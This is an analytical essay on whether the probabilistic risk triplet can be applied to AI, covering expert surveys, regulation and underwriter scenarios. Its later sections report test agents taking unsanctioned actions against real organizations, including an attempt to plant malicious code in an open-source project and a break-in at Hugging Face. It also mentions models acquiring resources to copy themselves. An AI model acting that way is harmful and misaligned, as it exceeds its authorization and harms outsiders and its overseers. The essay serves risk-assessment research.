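The assessors choose from ten levels, each covering a band of likelihoods, and rate severity on a scale from marginal to globally catastrophic. A workbook combines their ratings into a report card with overall estimates of risk. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that bands, which can each cover a factor of ten, are more suitable than exact probabilities when an event is new or very rare and there is little data.

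The method keeps all three parts of the triplet. It also requires assessors to record their evidence, assumptions and reasons for each estimate, which the 1981 definition does not. These records cover much of the background knowledge that Aven includes in the description of a risk.

The bands make the likelihoods harder to combine. Suppose an assessor puts the three probabilities in the formula between 0.1 and 1, between 0.01 and 0.1, and between 0.001 and 0.01. Multiplying the lower limits gives one in a million, and multiplying the upper limits gives one in a thousand. The product therefore spans a factor of 1,000, although each band spans only a factor of ten.

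Probability curves would give a narrower range. If every value within a band is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, and the three uncertainties are independent, there is a 90% chance that the product lies between about 5 and 210 in a million, a factor of 46. The extremes are unlikely because all three probabilities would have to be near the same end of their bands. The bands alone don't support this argument, because they don't show which values are more believable than others.

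But the narrower answer depends on two assumptions, and an assessor of a new AI system may have no good reason to make either. An assessor who has underestimated a model's capabilities may well have underestimated the harm from misuse too, which would make the extremes more likely. In that case the wide range reflects the uncertainty better. Kaplan and Garrick would still want a curve, but its shape would be largely a guess, as with Aven's divers.

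Bands also have the same weakness as NASA's colored grids, though having ten levels reduces it. A safeguard that cut a likelihood from 0.009 to 0.002 could leave the scenario in the same band.

### A panel of 272 experts

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The list came from an earlier review that had sorted most of the 1,725 risks in 74 published frameworks into 24 groups. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymized ratings and reasons, and could change their answers.

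For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. The scale covers many kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy. The upper levels are, for deaths and money:

| Level | Deaths or casualties | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
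| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

The experts gave estimates for two possible futures. In the first, organizations and governments carry on as they are, and the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The risks with the highest average severity were AI systems with dangerous capabilities, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, and competition between developers or states, with 16.6%. In the second future, people adopt practical safety measures. All 24 risks still had more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five had more than 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

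These numbers are easy to misread, partly because a risk counts as "catastrophic" if it either kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. If the threshold applies to total losses over the five years, AI would reach it by adding $20 billion a year. An expert could think that quite likely and still consider a million deaths from AI very unlikely. Triplets with separate columns for deaths and money would show the difference.

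The 24 risks also overlap. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The rows in a set of triplets must not overlap, and here overlap could greatly change the combined probability. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the risks were largely different names for the same few events, the chance could be little more than 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk. The survey cannot show which is closer to the truth.

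Saeri and colleagues explain that the percentages summarize the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, meaning nobody has checked whether events that such a panel rates as 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. They use 10% only as a convenient line for comparison, and note that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. They also acknowledge that two experts who rated the same risk may have imagined different chains of events.

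Kaplan and Garrick would not object to the numbers being beliefs, but the survey departs from their definition by leaving out the scenarios. "Competition between developers" is a heading that could cover many scenarios, and each expert estimates the likelihood and consequence of whatever they imagine. If two experts disagree, nobody can identify the step they disagree about, whereas the cybersecurity panel could when its members argued about deposits and police attention.

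The published ranges can also mislead. The 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval describes uncertainty in the panel's average, so it would narrow if more people took part, even if they all remained deeply unsure. It also does not show how much the panelists disagree. The average would be 20% if everyone said 20%, or if half said zero and half said 40%.

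The survey is still useful for deciding what to study first, because it ranks risks that no one has modeled in detail. The panel thought weapons and cyberattacks would remain dangerous even with safety measures, which is a reason to build more models like SaferAI's.

### What regulators ask developers to estimate

European regulators have begun to ask AI companies for such assessments. Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to model "systemic" risks, of which the Code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They also agree to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but they can use words or scores instead of numbers, so they don't have to publish a frequency.

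Developers had seldom gone further on their own, and according to Touzet and colleagues, the risk estimates available to the public at the end of 2025 were still largely measurements of what models could do. Murray and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where American regulators require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

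Touzet and colleagues suggest one way to bring AI closer to that. Regulators would decide how much risk society will tolerate, developers would model the risks of their systems, independent experts would check the models, and regulators would compare the results with the limit before allowing a system into use. Kaplan disliked limits of this kind, but a more immediate difficulty is that estimates of the same risk can vary widely. In the ransomware study, the human and imaginary experts started from the same scenario and the same figures for attacks without AI, yet their estimates of the increase in damage sometimes differed by a factor of ten or more. If a legal limit fell between the two estimates, whether a developer passed could depend on which experts it asked.

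## Whether general-purpose AI is too open-ended for the definition

A regulator who receives two estimates that differ by a factor of ten can ask which assumptions caused the difference. Some critics think general-purpose AI has a deeper problem, because they doubt that anyone can fill in the three columns of Kaplan and Garrick's table for it at all.

### A system without a plan

Kaplan told analysts to begin with the as-planned scenario and ask what could go wrong at each step. A Mars probe has such a plan, but a general-purpose model does not, because its developer supplies an ability and the customers decide what to do with it. The same output can also be a success in one use and a failure in another. If a model invents a convincing court case, that may be what a novelist wants, but a lawyer who cites the case will be in trouble.

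*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that general-purpose AI models are so open-ended that their risk is intractable to evaluate. They lack what self-driving car engineers call an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

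Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about method in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts. Classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes that analysts can broadly specify in advance how a system may fail. This suits a reactor, whose parts and operating limits are well understood. A language model works in open-ended settings, can fail in ways that hide the error, and produces its outputs by a process that nobody can easily inspect. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

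The best reply is to choose a use before listing the scenarios. Suppose a hospital has a model summarize doctors' notes for the night nurses. The plan is that the model reads the notes and lists the patient's medicines and allergies, and a nurse checks the summary against the chart. Departures from this plan are then easy to find. The model may leave out an allergy or confuse two patients, or the nurse may stop checking after a month of good summaries.

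Khlaaf similarly recommends a separate assessment for each application. Her checklist also covers the people involved, including those the model makes decisions about, and how harm could reach them. Each hazard then gets a severity and a likelihood. In one example, the hazard is a language model producing biased text, with a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. She therefore keeps all three parts of the triplet, and her objection is to assessing a model with no stated use.

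Khlaaf also warns that a system can do exactly what its designers wanted and still hurt someone. In her example, a self-driving car should move into the correct lane before a turn. It could do this by forcing another driver to brake hard, so the example adds a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make other road users speed up, slow down or swerve too sharply.

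The hospital can choose one use of the model to assess, but the model's developer cannot know every use in advance, and criminals will not disclose their plans. For misuse, analysts can instead start with a class of harm and work backward to its possible causes, as SaferAI did with ransomware. Reactor engineers also worked backward from melted fuel, but they understood the few physical processes that can cause it. Nobody has a comparable theory of all the ways to extort money from a company or manipulate voters.

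Jackson and colleagues conclude that models built from a few chosen scenarios may only give a lower bound on the total risk. Such a figure can show that a risk is already too high, or that one safeguard removes more of it than another, but not that the risk is below a limit. They also report that no objective criteria exist for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Two of those colleagues, Murray and Wisakanto, led the work on methods for AI described earlier, so they are acknowledging limits in their own field.

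The analysts' estimate of the risk from the listed scenarios may not even be a lower bound on the total risk. The total cannot be smaller than the true risk of those scenarios, but it can be smaller than the estimate. In the ransomware study, the number of criminal groups alone could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40.

### Three years without a disaster

The likelihood column is also hard to fill in, because developers replace their models every few months. A reactor changes slowly, so its record stays relevant for decades. A new AI model may have abilities that the last one lacked, and the last one's clean record is weak evidence of what people will do with them.

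Suppose that people have used models of some kind for three years without a certain type of disaster. The formula used earlier for unlisted reactor accidents gives a mean of 0.5/3, or 0.17 disasters a year. The analyst can be 95% confident that the frequency is below 1.92/3 = 0.64 a year, or one every 19 months. These figures are already too high to reassure anyone, and they treat all the models of the past three years as one machine. If a new model appeared every three months, the result depends on how much the earlier models count:

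| Weight given to earlier models | Effective record | Mean per year | 95th percentile per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 3 years | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Half as much for each generation back | About 6 months | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| None | 3 months | 2.0 | 7.7 |

An analyst has to choose the row by judging how similar the models are, because the record does not determine which row is right. That judgment changes the mean by a factor of 12.

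One reply is to count uses instead of years. If 1,000 hospitals use the latest model for three months, they accumulate 250 hospital-years. With no accidents, the mean is 0.002 per hospital-year, which is much more informative. But the calculation assumes that accidents in different hospitals are independent. Because every hospital runs a copy of the same model, a flaw that appears after an update could affect all of them on the same day. The reply also fails for a disaster that would strike society as a whole, because there is only one society to observe.

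Analysts can also do what Rasmussen did and split a rare event into steps that are easier to study. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking individual steps with controlled trials, such as those that measure how much better novice hackers do when they use a model. Most workshop participants also thought analysts should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, for example after the release of a much more capable model, rather than only on fixed dates.

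But the steps may be linked. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so both steps become easier together. The ransomware calculation has nine steps and four other quantities, which makes 78 pairs that could be linked. Most current risk models assume no such links. SaferAI's method of drawing all the values from one expert at a time captures some of these links.

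SaferAI's starting point, the damage criminals do without useful help from AI, is also getting harder to measure. As criminals adopt AI in ways investigators cannot see, investigators will have fewer attacks from which to estimate what criminals would have done without it.

Forecasters can check a flood model against past floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that there are no AI-caused catastrophes to check a model against, and that waiting for some would defeat the model's purpose. They suggest instead testing whether a result changes much when the inputs change, and comparing models built on different assumptions. If two models give different estimates of the yearly damage but the same safeguard helps most in both, a company can still choose that safeguard. Neither test shows that the estimates are correct, since several models can contain the same mistake.

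### Ten test runs out of 122

The best-known frequencies for AI come from tests. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported running 122 attempts at a hacking exercise. In ten, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

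Scientific American reports that the project's maintainer rejected the code and that the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Some incidents elsewhere were worse. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports, based on disclosures by two testing organizations, that the models sometimes compromised other people's systems.

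Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%) under the institute's conditions, but this share cannot go into a table as a yearly frequency. The agents had a hacking task and internet access, and Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, notes that the institute had disabled the filters that normally block misuse in cyberattacks. A yearly frequency would also require the number of runs in a year. If testers made 1,000 runs a year under the same conditions, they could expect about 82 with unsanctioned actions. A low rate per run can still mean a high rate per year. In ordinary use, for example, the chance per run might be one in a million, but a billion runs a year would then produce about 1,000 incidents (all three figures are invented).

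The 8.2% also combines runs of seven models, so it does not describe any particular one. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore accounts for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, and five models account for none. If the institute had divided the runs evenly, with about 17 for each model, the rate would be about 50% for Mythos 5 and 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The total may also mix two different tasks, because the institute's summary describes one exercise, while its technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), describes two.

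The runs also may not have been independent, because some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. If one agent's actions made the next agent's easier, ten runs provide less information than ten independent trials would.

The institute's result belongs at one fork of an event tree, like the failure rate of a pump. It measures how often an agent with a hacking task, internet access and no filters goes beyond its instructions. The analyst still needs to know how often those conditions occur outside a test, and how often the resulting action does damage.

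### Harm that arrives without an accident

Both of these problems concern events that somebody could recognize, but some harms from AI have no moment when anything goes wrong. If employers use a hiring model that slightly favors one group, each rejected applicant may see nothing unusual, and there is no initiating event to put at the start of an event tree.

The format can still represent this case. The scenario is "employers use the model for a year", and its likelihood is close to 1. Suppose a million applicants belong to the disadvantaged group, and the model lowers their chance of getting a job from 10% to 8.5%. The consequence is that 15,000 fewer of them get jobs. If the other group gains those jobs, total employment doesn't change, so an analyst who reports only that total will find no harm. The definition allows separate columns for the two groups, which would show the harm.

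Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, thinks that the language of risk is part of the problem. On this view, the probability and impact of some harms are incalculable, and the choice of what to measure reflects dominant ideas about whose interests matter. The second complaint is fair for any table of triplets, because somebody has to choose the columns. It supports giving more people a say in that choice, but it does less to show that the table is useless, since a group left out can point to the missing column.

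Lawmakers can also act without filling in the table of scenarios, likelihoods and consequences. The European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems, such as those that score people's social behavior and most of those that infer workers' emotions. Neither ban depends on a company's estimate of how often harm would occur.

Slow and cumulative harms are harder to fit to the definition. Suppose people gradually stop trusting photographs because so many are fake. This harm has no obvious end state, and each year's loss of trust may affect the next. An analyst can choose something measurable and a date, such as the share of people who trust news photographs in 2035. Climate scientists do this with temperatures and sea levels, but they have models that connect those measurements to their causes. Nobody can say with much confidence how far trust in photographs would have fallen without AI.

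### Scenarios written for underwriters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) extend the objection about missing scenarios. (This is Carson Ezell, not the Barry Ezell who defended probabilities for terrorist attacks.) They compare AI with a new drug. Doctors may not know how likely a drug is to damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how serious it is. Advanced AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined.

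Their argument is partly mathematical. A probability is a share of some whole, so events assigned probabilities must not overlap, and somebody must be able to describe them. When nobody can list the outcomes, "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning".

Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category partly resolves Carpenter and colleagues' objection. The events "a listed disaster happens first", "an unlisted disaster happens first" and "no disaster happens" do not overlap, and their probabilities add up to 1. An analyst can describe the second event without knowing what the disaster will be. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that some theorists, such as de Finetti, do not accept the standard mathematical requirement. But the objection still applies to the consequence column, which the "other" category leaves blank.

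They propose to shrink the unlisted part by inventing disasters systematically. They base this on an exercise that the U.S. government already runs for terrorism insurance. One year, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium through Atlanta, and gave them the street corner, the time of day and the wind speed.

Under the proposal, an agency would write a detailed account of an AI catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, whose usual job is to price insurance, would estimate its probability over a given period and the loss if it happened. The agency would combine these figures with those for disasters that have already occurred, publish the result, and write another story. After each round, the estimated loss per year is:

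λ_O × ξ_O + λ_I × ξ_I

Here λ is the number of events per year and ξ is the average loss per event. O marks the kinds of event people have observed, and I marks the kinds they have only imagined.

Suppose observed incidents happen twice a year and cost 5 million dollars each, and the underwriters expect an imagined disaster once in 100 years at a cost of 5 billion. The expected loss is 10 + 50 = 60 million dollars a year. An analyst who skipped the exercise might still notice a fifth of the imagined risk, and would estimate 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20 million. Carpenter and colleagues call the 40 million dollar difference a bias.

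The calculation measures how much an analyst misses by ignoring the stories, but that gap is a bias only if the underwriters gave the stories the right probabilities. If the imagined disaster happens once in 10,000 years, the true total is 10.5 million, and the analyst who skipped the exercise is closer. Carpenter and colleagues examine the danger of exaggeration and hope that separating writers from underwriters will reduce it, because an underwriter has less reason to believe a dramatic story that someone else wrote.

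Another difficulty is that any story told in such precise detail is very unlikely to happen. The chance of a bomb at that corner of Atlanta on that morning is practically zero. Yet if 10,000 such stories each had a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 1 in 100. The underwriters would therefore have to decide how many similar attacks the Atlanta story represents before adding its likelihood to the total. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much of a story's detail an underwriter needs.

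The procedure produces each part of the triplet (a described scenario, a likelihood and a consequence) and adds a way to keep finding more scenarios. The formula then reduces these to an average loss, so the agency would also have to publish the underlying table to meet Kaplan and Garrick's definition.

The calculation leaves some of the original problem unsolved. By design, it covers only sudden losses, so it would not include the decline of trust in photographs. It gives no number for disasters that are still unimagined, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have written many scenarios may underestimate what remains. It also assumes that disasters occur independently, though one successful attack may inspire others. An AI system with harmful aims could read the published scenarios and do something that is not among them. To prevent this, Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping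 some scenarios secret, which would also make them harder for outsiders to check.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI later described how its models carried out the attack, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*.

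Published lists already included the general danger. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues named the ability of AI systems to find and exploit vulnerabilities on their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes an entry on automated cyberattacks from the policy of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind category for models that acquire resources to run more copies of themselves.

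A more detailed list would have missed the July break-in. All nine of SaferAI's cyberattack scenarios begin with a human attacker who chooses a target, and none with a company losing control of a test of its own model. The review of safety policies gave G42 only 10% for its published risk models, because the policy named types of attack without tracing the steps that lead to harm. It also gave the company 0% for outside searches for new kinds of risk. A heading such as "automated cyberattacks" covers the break-in, but gives a tester no particular reason to check how well the test is isolated.

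The event also changes any estimate based on a record with no events. With the prior used above, one event in three years raises the mean from 0.5/3 = 0.17 a year to 1.5/3 = 0.5. The first event triples the estimate however long the record is, because the numerator goes from 0.5 to 1.5. The 90% interval after one event runs from about 0.06 to 1.3 a year, so the analyst still knows very little about the frequency. With a prior that treats all frequencies as equally probable, the first event would double the estimate rather than triple it.

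This estimate is for break-ins, most of which are not catastrophes. If we assume that one in 100 would lead to a catastrophe (an invented figure), the July event raises the estimate for catastrophes from about 0.0017 to 0.005 a year. The event is evidence about how often break-ins happen, but it provides little evidence about how many of them would lead to catastrophes.

The agents in the UK tests attacked outsiders later the same month. An analyst could count this as a second event and estimate a frequency of 2.5/3, or 0.83 a year, but the formula assumes a constant frequency. Two incidents in the last month of a three-year record suggest that the frequency has risen, perhaps because the newest models are more capable or because testers now give them more freedom. If so, the earlier years without incidents are a poor guide to the present, which is consistent with the table of effective records.

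### How much the evaluators know

Aven wanted estimates that rest on a single event to come with a rating of the knowledge behind them, and researchers have begun to apply such ratings to AI. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of bias in hiring tools. Only one of the 21 common metrics they examined could express uncertainty as a probability. In 75% of cases, researchers reported no estimate of how much their results might vary.

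The omission can change whether a tool is judged fair. Under a common rule, a selection process is unfair if it accepts one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. A tool that is expected to have a ratio of 0.85 between these rates seems to pass. If the ratio follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the chance that it falls below 0.8 is 16%. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the chance is 31% (both standard deviations are invented). For a tool with an expected ratio of 0.75, the larger standard deviation lowers the chance of an unfair result from 84% to 69%.

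These percentages don't show whether 0.8 is the right threshold, and more test data wouldn't either. Wilson and colleagues note that the threshold comes from legal tradition and that no evidence shows that it measures unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9. They recommend stating such doubts openly and giving a range of probabilities where a single figure would imply more knowledge than the evaluator has. For example, an evaluator might say that a model has a 25% to 50% chance of giving false information.

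They would then use Flage and Aven's criteria to rate the knowledge behind the range as strong, moderate or weak. The UK institute's count of ten runs could rest on strong knowledge, because its staff investigated what the agents did. A yearly frequency of attacks in ordinary use would rest on weak knowledge, because reliable data are missing and nobody understands well why the agents behaved as they did.

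Wilson and colleagues stress that "weak" describes the knowledge behind an assessment, not the assessment's quality. A team that applies sound methods to scarce data should report weak knowledge, and its work may still be better than that of a team with more data and hidden assumptions. Wilson and colleagues have designed an AI Risk Report Card to present such ratings to employers, regulators and job seekers, and say that researchers still need to test whether it is useful to these groups.
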